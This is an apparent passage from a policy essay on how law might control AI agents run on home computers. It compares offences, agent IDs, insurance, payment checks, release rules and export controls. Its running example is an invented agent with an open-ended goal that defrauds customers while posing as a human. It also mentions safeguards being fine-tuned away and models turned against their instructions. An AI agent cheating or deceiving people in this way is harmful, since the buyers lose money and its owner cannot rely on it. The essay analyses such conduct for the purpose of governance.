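A legislature could order owners to check. It could also make them register or insure their agents, or keep certain software off their computers. Whether any of this works depends on the deployer. The careless deployer in the invented case would probably obey a rule that was well known and easy to follow, but a defiant one would knowingly break it.

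### An offence of leaving an agent unsupervised

An endangerment offence punishes someone for creating a risk, even if no harm results, so a prosecutor would not have to show that the careless deployer intended fraud. Drink-driving laws work this way, since a driver who is over the limit commits an offence even on a journey that ends safely. Many American states have a general offence of reckless endangerment, but it usually covers only a danger of death or serious injury. A legislature that wanted to protect people's savings from agents would have to write a new offence.

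*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove what the user was thinking. It reserves offences of intent for people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a reason why this need not be unfair. Foreseeability depends on the kind of harm, not on exactly how it came about, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, not an excuse. The paper concludes that a responsible director or public official could not authorise such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. Unlike directors and officials, though, a person at home has no colleagues who may object.

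"Open-ended" would be hard to define. A ban on telling an agent to make "as much as possible" would be easy to evade, because a user could tell it to make a billion dollars and then stop, which is technically a limited goal. A limit on running time alone would catch harmless agents, such as one that keeps a greenhouse warm indefinitely. It would probably be better to ignore the wording of the goal and look at what the agent can do and what would stop it. It might be an offence to run an agent that can spend money, make contracts or message strangers, unless it has a cap on its spending and income, an end date within 30 days, and a weekly review of its messages and transactions.

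Under that rule, the deployer in the invented case would have had to look at the agent's transactions after a week, when the losses stood at $56,000. After 30 days, when the losses stood at $240,000, the agent would have stopped unless the deployer renewed it, which some people would do without reading anything.

Police can enforce drink-driving laws because people drive on public roads. An agent runs on a private computer, and police normally need a warrant and a reason to suspect a crime before they can search one. They would therefore discover most breaches while investigating something else, after the harm had happened. On the invented figures, the chance of punishment would then be 0.5%, the same as for the fraud itself, and the police would lose the advantage of acting early.

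The offence would still make a conviction easier once the police had found the deployer. The agent's log would show whether it had a spending cap and whether anyone had opened its messages, so the prosecutor would not have to prove what the deployer knew about agents that cheat. The offence would also remove the reason present law gives deployers not to check what their agents are doing.

Careless people might comply mainly because their software prompted them to. If the popular programs for running agents asked for a budget and an end date before they started, most users would probably fill them in, much as they accept other default settings. A defiant deployer would switch the limits off. The burden on everyone else would be modest as long as the police used the offence only against people they had already found. Enforcing it more actively would mean inspecting home computers, including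 those of the great majority whose agents do no harm.

### Identifiers and registration

A different approach is to make agents carry IDs, much as cars carry number plates. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of a system, such as one user's session with a chatbot. The ID has a unique string, with one part identifying the system and the other the instance. It also contains or links to information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), the purpose is to link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

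Existing traces are poor at identifying individual agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents started from the same release share the same hash, a short code computed from the weights, so the hash cannot tell them apart. Network addresses may not reliably identify an agent either, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with telephone scams. Someone starts an agent that creates several others, perhaps through different AI providers, and has each of them call victims. The telephone company records the ID of the agent behind every call. When victims complain, the police trace the IDs back to the original agent and then to its user. Chan and colleagues note that the police could instead ask internet providers to trace the agents' network addresses, so IDs would save time but might not solve a case that the police couldn't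 solve without them.

An ID is useful only if the deployer cannot forge it or attach someone else's. The provider of a hosted model can sign the ID, but when people run agents themselves, there is no provider to do so. Chan and colleagues leave the practical details for future work, but suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates browsers use to check websites. Let's Encrypt confirms that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. A similar service for agents could tell a payment company that an agent it had banned was back, but not whose agent it was. To find that out, the service would have to register deployers using identity documents such as passports.

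A deployer who defies the rules can also let the agent pose as a human, as the agent in the invented case already does. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services could restrict visitors who show no ID and fail a test designed to tell people from software, though they acknowledge that software is increasingly able to pass such tests. Marketplaces and email services also serve people, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that such services would find it harder to demand IDs than a service that deals only with agents, which could do so easily.

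The United States has tried something similar with drones. A rule called Remote ID requires most of them to broadcast an identification number and their location as they fly, so that the police can look up who is responsible. *Remote ID Technology for Drones*, a 2024 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, depicts an application that would let officers consult the register of owners. But Magill (2024) reports in *GAO Report* that the Federal Aviation Administration "has limited resources to support" local police in using the technology. According to DRONELIFE (2025), a study funded by the agency recommended more sensors, along with incentives or enforcement to increase compliance.

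Rupprecht Law, a firm that specialises in drones, counted 4,612 registered aircraft from four manufacturers that appeared to break the rule, about 62% of those manufacturers' registered aircraft. The figure does not describe American drones in general, but these owners had put their aircraft on a government register, so they were probably not trying to hide. Operators very rarely complied when their aircraft came without a transmitter and they had to add one. The firm suspects that many of them don't know the rule exists.

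This suggests that careless deployers would use an ID if their agent software came with one, but seldom otherwise. Defiant deployers would remove it, and they would be harder to catch than drone pilots, because an officer can see a drone and its pilot is usually within a few miles, while an agent has no physical presence to notice.

Honest users would lose some privacy under the system. Chan and colleagues warn that advertisers could track an ID across services, as they do with cookies, and that hackers or an overreaching government could obtain the list linking IDs to people. If someone used another person's ID for a crime, the ID's owner might not have the expertise to explain what had happened. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments, mostly where agents move large sums or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. That advice is sensible,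 but it would let a deployer who defies the rules keep using services without an ID.

### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Strict liability by itself changes little for a deployer who cannot pay damages. Compulsory insurance would cover those damages, and the insurer would set a premium for the agent before it started.

The price of insurance could give deployers a reason to cap an agent's payments, which the threat of a lawsuit does not. If each agent has a 10% chance of committing fraud, the fair premium is $200,000 for one with no cap and $4,000 for one capped at $40,000, so setting the cap would save the deployer $196,000. The insurer could also check a cap more easily than a promise to read the agent's messages every week, because the payment company could enforce the cap and confirm that it was in place.

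However, nobody knows the 10% figure. Car insurers set premiums from records of millions of accidents, but many harms by home agents would be recorded as ordinary fraud. The first premiums would be guesses, and if insurers guessed high out of caution, they could drive out hobbyists whose agents were harmless. Insurance policies also usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so an insurer facing a $2 million claim would have good reason to argue that the deployer had known about the fraud. Victims would then face the same argument about state of mind that strict liability was meant to avoid. A statute could make the insurer pay the victims first and pursue the deployer afterwards.

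Compulsory insurance also needs somebody to check that people have it. Cars have number plates and police can stop them, yet the insurance industry estimates that about one American driver in seven is uninsured. For agents, the obvious choice is the company that holds the payment account, which could ask for proof of cover before letting software use it. Careless deployers would then learn of the duty in time, but defiant ones would falsely declare that no software is involved. Only a common fund, like those that pay the victims of uninsured drivers, would help the people their agents cheated. Insurers would probably want to see the logs of the agents they cover.

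### Duties on the services an agent needs

Identifiers and insurance both depend on the companies that hold an agent's accounts, and a government could regulate those companies directly. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring banks to obtain an ID when an AI system makes a large transaction. American law already makes online marketplaces verify the identity of anyone who sells at least 200 new items for at least $5,000 in a year, a threshold that an agent taking $8,000 a day could pass quickly. Such duties apply at sign-up and at each payment, often before much harm is done. They restrict defiant deployers as well as careless ones, because the company does the checking and regulators can find the company. A determined deployer can still use someone else's documents or spread sales over many small accounts. Honest users would have to show ID more often and wait longer for their money, and some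 people without documents would be unable to sell at all.

### Offences of possessing or supplying a tool

Some laws punish people for having or sharing a tool before anyone uses it. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, does this for AI tools that produce sexual images of children. The section on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating such images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that purpose. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives a maximum sentence of five years. In July 2026 the official text still described the section as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

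This rule covers the development of one kind of model as well as its use. Someone who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose and publishes it commits the offence when they adapt the model and again when they supply it, even if nobody downloads it. Few open-source advocates would object, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat such images as harmful in any context.

The rule is workable because the tool has one purpose. The agent in the invented case is much harder to ban, since the same weights could run an honest bookshop. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 already makes it a crime to possess articles, including computer programs, for use in fraud, but courts require the possessor to intend that someone will use them that way, and a careless deployer doesn't. A legislature could instead ban models stripped of their safety training. That would have given the police a simple charge against the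 BOSSAI operator, but they would still have had to find the operator first.

A wider ban would also restrict people who study these models. Developers in Britain could not test whether their models would produce child abuse images, because making or possessing such images was a crime, according to the government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The government had to create a legal way to do the tests. Enforcement can also be intrusive. The 2026 act lets border officers require travellers to unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying digital abuse images. Most people would accept that power for such images, but perhaps not for a language model whose safeguards have been removed.

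American legislators once narrowed a similar proposal. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. That protects innocent publishers, but it again makes guilt depend on what the accused knew.

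| Proposal | When it takes effect | Effect on a careless deployer | Effect on a defiant deployer | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence of leaving an agent unsupervised | From the first day on paper, usually after harm in practice | Good if agent software includes the limits | Easier to convict once found | Record-keeping; inspections of homes if the police enforce it actively |
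| Identifiers and registration | When the agent uses an account | Good if the ID comes with the software | Very little, because the agent can pose as a person | Tracking across services, less anonymity |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | When the deployer buys cover | Good if a service asks for proof | Very little, though a common fund could pay victims | Premiums, and insurers reading logs |
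| Duties on services | At sign-up and at each payment | Good | Some, though false documents still work | Identity checks and delays |
| Tool offences | When someone makes, shares or keeps the tool | Almost none, since an ordinary model is legal | Some, mainly by making tools harder to find | Obstacles to research, searches of devices |

### Making targets harder to harm

Supporters of use-based regulation can reply that the law does not have to find every deployer if it makes their agents less dangerous, just as a lock keeps out burglars the police would never have identified.

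Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take roughly this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences beyond training models to behave well and keeping dangerous ones from people who would misuse them. They call resilience the most neglected of those defences and want it to "become central".

In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue mainly that keeping models out of reach relies on a single chokepoint, which one cheaper way of training could remove, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. When self-copying programs began to spread through the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating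 systems, and got better at distributing patches. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biology, where firms that make synthetic DNA can screen for suspicious orders whether or not AI was involved.

The essay concedes that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are likely to be at real risk during the transition. It also concedes that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, areas in which the American federal government is not known for its competence.

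Another difficulty is that attackers can adopt AI faster than the organisations they target. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. But an attacker, as the later essay accepts, does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. A hospital could easily spend a year approving an AI tool to defend its network, while someone at home could take only an afternoon to start an agent that attacks it.

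### How quickly people fix the flaws that AI finds

Software security is the best test of whether defenders can keep up. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. After a month they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress now depended mainly on how quickly people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than on finding them. Some of the volunteers who maintain open-source software had asked Anthropic to slow down.

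Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's count for open-source projects in May. Anthropic (2026) gave new figures in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

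The share of flaws that were patched doubled in just over five months, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic sent out between six and seven new reports for every new patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes and 15 new ones in two months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

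Some of the reports in the backlog are wrong, so it is less alarming than its size suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as minor. Wrong reports still add to the workload, because someone has to read each one to rule it out.

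Well-funded companies fix flaws faster. In 2026, Google fixed flaws that outsiders reported in its Chrome browser in a median of 36 to 45 days, and in 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and software flaws. Elsewhere the pace has hardly changed. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software companies, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This is mildly encouraging because the surge in reports had not slowed fixes much, although the median for the latest quarter was 148 days, based on only 28 cases. These medians leave out flaws that nobody has fixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its measures of repair speed.

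A patch protects nobody until people install it. CyberScoop reports on a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, which found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures predate Project Glasswing. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) finds that between 60% and 70% of such flaws are still open after a week, almost regardless of how mature an organisation's security is. It notes that AI has become fairly good at writing patches, and suggests that writing them is probably not what delays defenders.

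Attackers have not used most of these flaws so far. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, and the finding does suggest that defenders can leave many flaws open for a while without disaster. It is weaker evidence about the future, when more people will have capable models at home.

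For the victims in the invented case, who lost money to a dishonest seller, resilience would mean better checks on payments, because patching would not have helped them. For example, a bank in Project Glasswing used Anthropic's model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. A marketplace could hold each payment for two weeks and refund buyers who received nothing, without knowing who the seller was. But nobody noticed the invented fraud for 250 days, so the marketplace would have to detect something its customers had missed. Better checks on payments also would not help someone an agent had defamed.

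Resilience can be combined with restrictions on models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, although they think keeping capabilities out of general reach can gain a few months at most. Those months may matter. If a software company takes 96 to 119 days to fix a flaw and its customers take another 43 to install the patch, the whole process takes roughly five months, though these figures come from different samples. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyberattacks. Defenders who start when a closed model first finds a flaw may therefore finish at about the time a model that can also find it becomes available to download, and many will take longer than the median.

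## Would rules on development work better once anyone can copy the weights?

A rule on release could keep a dangerous model off the internet until defenders were ready for it. It could also make developers check how a model behaves before releasing it. But it can't recall weights that are already public, and an American law has little power over the Chinese companies that now publish the best open-weight models.

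### What a rule can do before release

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it controls every copy and can monitor, patch or withdraw the model. A legislature that wants the developer to use these powers has to act while the developer still has them, by requiring tests or by delaying or forbidding publication.

Developers are also easier to regulate than deployers. In Shavell's comparison of liability with safety rules, a large developer does well on ability to pay and on the chance of facing a lawsuit, both of which counted against the anonymous individual. Inspectors would have only a few dozen firms to visit. Developers are weaker on knowledge, because although they understand the model better than anyone, they have to guess what strangers will do with it.

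Tests before release could reduce the guesswork, and they don't depend on finding the deployer. Suppose an independent laboratory gave a model a simulated shop, a payment account and an unlimited goal, and ran it 1,000 times. If the model cheated customers in 100 runs, the 10% chance of fraud in the invented case would no longer be a pure guess. Insurers could use the figure to set premiums. A warning on the download page would make it harder for a deployer to claim they were unaware of the risk, and awareness is often what separates recklessness from negligence. The developer might also train most of the cheating out of the model.

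Even a temporary delay can be useful. Anthropic announced a model with strong hacking abilities and shared it only with its partners in Project Glasswing. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and no meaningful safeguards. By this account, holding the model back gave defenders about five months. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but a law could require it of every developer in its jurisdiction. The extra time would still end when someone outside that jurisdiction published an equally capable model.

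### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first performed as well as today's best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many tests of general ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared hacking skills in a similar way for Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on whole computer networks.

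| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |

Raschka's figure of 93 days combines two periods. When the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December. The 64 days are more relevant to a rule on release, because they measure how long that level of ability was available only from companies that could monitor its use. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier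 with private models, in which case the developers had more warning than the figures suggest.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but Lee and Barry's later estimate is near the top of AISI's new range. For general ability, Epoch AI reported an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

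These estimates describe the largest open-weight models, which are too large for home computers. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion weights. Compressed as tightly as the Meta model that runs on a gaming card, it would take up about 620 gigabytes, while the card has 24 gigabytes of memory. People at home therefore wait longer for a given level of ability, perhaps 6 to 12 months if Epoch AI's 2025 estimate still holds. A regulator that monitored the large models would have some warning of what home computers could soon do.

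### Old, small and altered models

A law passed in 2027 could not recall models that people downloaded in 2026, so the person in the invented case could keep using the same file for years. Still, most people replace their models when better ones come out, so a rule on new releases would gradually affect more of what they run. It would least affect someone content with an old model, and small frauds may not require a new one.

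The computing threshold in SB 1047 and the later state laws also leaves out nearly every model small enough to run at home. A legislature could instead require tests of any model that performs well enough as an agent. But someone would have to find out which models those were, and Hugging Face hosts well over a million, many of them hobbyists' variations on other people's models. Requiring tests of them all would be absurd, but a requirement limited to a few popular base models would be manageable and would cover the models that most careless people use.

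*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments might treat open-weight models, warns that users can get around built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. This is easier when the developer has only trained the model to refuse hacking requests, because the model still has the knowledge. If the developer left the relevant material out of training, the user has to supply it. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Somebody with the right data and enough skill could presumably restore some of the ability.

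Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model would not prevent fraud, because an honest online shop and a dishonest one need a model with the same abilities. A developer can only train the model to be less likely to cheat, and a professional swindler would reverse that training even if a careless owner would not. So a rule on development would protect people mainly from agents whose owners mean no harm, unless the danger comes from knowledge that a developer can leave out.

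### When the best open-weight models are Chinese

Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and recent versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. According to Raschka's comparison, Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, 27 days after a Chinese model with a higher score became available. If an American regulator had blocked Ergo, a fraudster in Ohio could still have downloaded the stronger Chinese model.

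A state has even less power than the federal government and cannot negotiate with Beijing. California can fine an American developer, but a Chinese company with no office or money in the state could ignore the bill. The state could put legal duties on American hosts, which would make foreign models less convenient to get.

A rule that affected only American developers might even leave careless users worse off. If it discouraged American firms from publishing models, a hobbyist who would have downloaded one of theirs might choose a less safe Chinese one. Independent tests have found Chinese models much easier than American ones to turn against their instructions or their users, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer.

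This objection is a good one against strict rules on models no better than those people can already download, but it is much weaker for the most capable models, which are American and closed. On Raschka's index in early December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. If Anthropic released Fable 5.2's weights, everyone would have access to abilities that no open-weight model has now. An American rule could prevent that, however many Chinese models were available, although Anthropic has shown no sign of wanting to release the weights.

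Where regulation cannot reach, Hedlin would have the federal government promise to buy open-weight models from American developers if the models met set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, and Hedlin thinks the program would cost tens of billions of dollars. The standards would work rather like a rule on development, except that firms would choose to meet them in order to be paid. Hedlin also argues that China would find an American proposal for joint safety rules more credible if the United States had leading open-weight models of its own to regulate. Otherwise, Beijing might see the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's industry.

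### Export controls

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but it excluded open-weight models and any closed model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. American export law generally does not cover technology that anyone can obtain freely. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November.

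A more recent order shows how much easier it is to control a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Whether or not the order was lawful, it took both models out of use worldwide, but people would have gone on running them if Anthropic had published the weights.

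Khawam argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". Computing power is an obvious one, since developers need huge amounts of it to train a leading model and cannot download it. Commerce's November rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule is partly meant to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models. If it works, it could slow Chinese releases that no American safety law can forbid. It would also slow safe releases, and it would not affect the home computer in the invented case, which runs a finished model on a single gaming card.

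Others expect less from such controls. Stout would abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs. An article in Just Security defends them for equipment that makes advanced chips, but argues that they can only buy time in AI, because people around the world now share and adapt models. An earlier Just Security article would have policymakers assess each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release, instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries. That point is closer to the invented case, because an export control would do nothing about an American who defrauds other Americans.

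According to an article in Lawfare, the Trump administration has reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict its access to American technology. Liability might well persuade cloud companies to drop those models. But some customers might then run them on private machines, where nobody can keep records or close accounts as cloud companies can.

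### Bans and scheduled releases

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whether the law forbids developers to publish weights, websites to host them, or individuals to download or run them. Officials can usually identify the companies that publish or host weights. To enforce a ban on individuals, police would have to find out what is on private computers, so a ban on running models would be as hard to enforce as any other rule on use.

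A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that compulsory safety reviews are pointless unless the government bans models that fail them. The article also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that people share published weights around the world "in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng is probably right about determined criminals. But the person in the invented case is careless, and most careless people get their models from a well-known website. If that website removed a model that failed its review, few of them would look for a copy elsewhere.

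The White House's review of leading models was voluntary in August 2026 and reportedly covered only certain closed ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is odd, because the developer of a closed model can still correct a fault that reviewers miss. A ban on open-weight models might also take useful tools away from defenders. The same article reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself.

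The Manhattan Institute paper proposes combining testing with an incentive to release more models. Leading American laboratories want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a better one. Under the proposal, laboratories would get the exemption if they agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper argues that people choose Chinese models partly because American releases are occasional and voluntary, so nobody can plan around them.

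The proposal deals with the Chinese lead better than a ban does. It might give careless users a tested American model good enough that they stop looking for others. But a laboratory that did not want the antitrust exemption would have no obligations under the proposal, and a company that had promised yearly releases would have a reason to want lenient evaluators. The schedule would also need an exception for any year when no suitable model passed.

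Other governments have their own reasons to oppose a ban. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, connects the future of open weights with AI sovereignty, which usually means a country's ability to run important AI systems without depending on another country. Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June that a letter from the Commerce Department could cut them off. A hospital in Brazil that runs its own copy of an open-weight model does not face that risk. If American firms stopped publishing models, governments that wanted this independence would probably turn to Chinese models.

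### Are weights speech?

The US Constitution may limit what a release rule can require. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. Such a scheme would be more likely to survive if courts later decided that weights were speech.

The nearest precedents concern encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that national security might justify some restrictions. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects weights, because nobody learns anything from reading a list of them as a programmer does from reading source code. But publishing weights lets researchers examine how a model works, and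 a developer's choices about how the model should answer may be expressive.

Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the state's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and that the court must rule promptly. Under a similar rule for weights, a regulator might have 60 days to test a model and then have to publish its approval or persuade a judge that the danger was real. Requiring a developer to test its model and publish the results would restrict speech less than a licence, although companies can also challenge laws that compel them to speak.

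Rules on use are clearly easier to defend under the First Amendment than rules on development. The amendment does not protect fraud, so a law that punishes an agent's owner for cheating customers raises few free-speech problems.

### Making developers pay

A legislature could let developers publish weights but make them pay for some of the resulting harm. Suppose 1,000 people run the same model as carelessly as the person in the invented case. If each agent has a 10% chance of committing fraud, about 100 would do so, and the victims would lose $200 million. Suppose the developer could halve that chance by spending $20 million on extra training and tests before release. This would prevent $100 million of losses.

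If each deployer spent $10,000 on supervision, together they would prevent all $200 million of losses for $10 million. But each expects to pay only $500 in damages, so most would not bother. The developer's precaution may therefore be the only one anyone takes, even though it costs more and is less effective.

Under developer liability, victims must still prove which model the agent was running. If they could do so in 5% of cases, the developer would expect to pay for five frauds, or $10 million. Halving the risk would save it $5 million, too little to justify a precaution that costs $20 million. Damages could be raised to $40 million for each proven fraud to make up for the unproven ones. That makes no difference to a deployer with only $100,000, but the developer would then expect to pay $200 million, and the precaution would save it $100 million.

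In practice, $40 million would be 20 times the victims' loss, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the loss will seldom be constitutional. If punitive damages were nine times the loss, on top of ordinary damages, the developer would expect to pay $100 million. The precaution would save it $50 million, so it would still be worthwhile.

A developer could still blame the deployer's carelessness or changes someone else made to the model. Holding the developer liable only for misconduct that its original version also showed in tests would address the objection about changes and give the developer a reason to test. It might also give the developer a reason to test badly, unless an independent laboratory ran the tests.

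Liability is also harsher on open-weight developers because they give their models away and, unlike hosted providers, can't raise prices to cover what they expect to pay. This is one reason open-source advocates fear that liability would end open release. Victims might also struggle to collect from a developer in China. In that case, liability would fall mostly on American developers, whose models are not the most capable ones that people can download.

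### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the few large companies that build the most powerful AI, much as banking regulators supervise a bank and not only its individual loans. The rules would apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research and development passed some level, such as $1 billion. They argue that computing thresholds for individual models go out of date quickly, and that many risks depend on how a company behaves, including how it protects its secrets and uses its own models internally.

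Laws in California, New York and Illinois take a developer's revenue into account, but they apply only to developers of models above the computing threshold. A rule based entirely on the company could cover smaller models too. Meta's 30-billion-weight model falls below the threshold, for example, but a regulator could require a company as large as Meta to test anything it publishes for use as an agent, whatever the model's size.

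Regulating developers that spend above a set amount, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would close part of the gap for models run at home without burdening hobbyists or universities. It would not reach an anonymous group that alters Meta's model and publishes the result, or a small laboratory that spends too little to be covered. A large Chinese developer might meet the spending test and still ignore the regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan were mainly concerned with the gravest risks from the most advanced AI, so extending their approach to marketplace fraud would take it well beyond its purpose.

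### Five cases compared

A country's rules on use apply to deployers within its borders, wherever their models came from, but do little about deployers abroad. Rules on release apply to domestic developers, so they protect people from deployers anywhere, though they do little about models developed in other countries.

| Case | Rules on use | Rules on development |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's product | Strong. The firm has an address, records and money to pay damages. | Useful for faults that the firm could not find itself, and otherwise mostly an extra cost. |
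| A careless hobbyist | Moderate. Default limits in agent software and checks by payment companies help, but the threat of damages does little. | Fairly good if the hobbyist uses a tested model, because there is no reason to undo its training. |
| An anonymous deployer in the same country | Weak until something leads investigators to a name. Marketplaces and banks can still block some of the harm. | Can delay access to new abilities. Weak against someone who uses an old or altered model. |
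| A deployer abroad | Very weak unless the other government cooperates. Checks on payments still help. | The same as for a deployer at home, because the developer's duties do not depend on who downloads the model. |
| A model released abroad | Unchanged. The rules apply to anyone in the country who runs it. | Weak. Limits on hosts and chips can slow its spread or its successors, but cannot prevent the release. |
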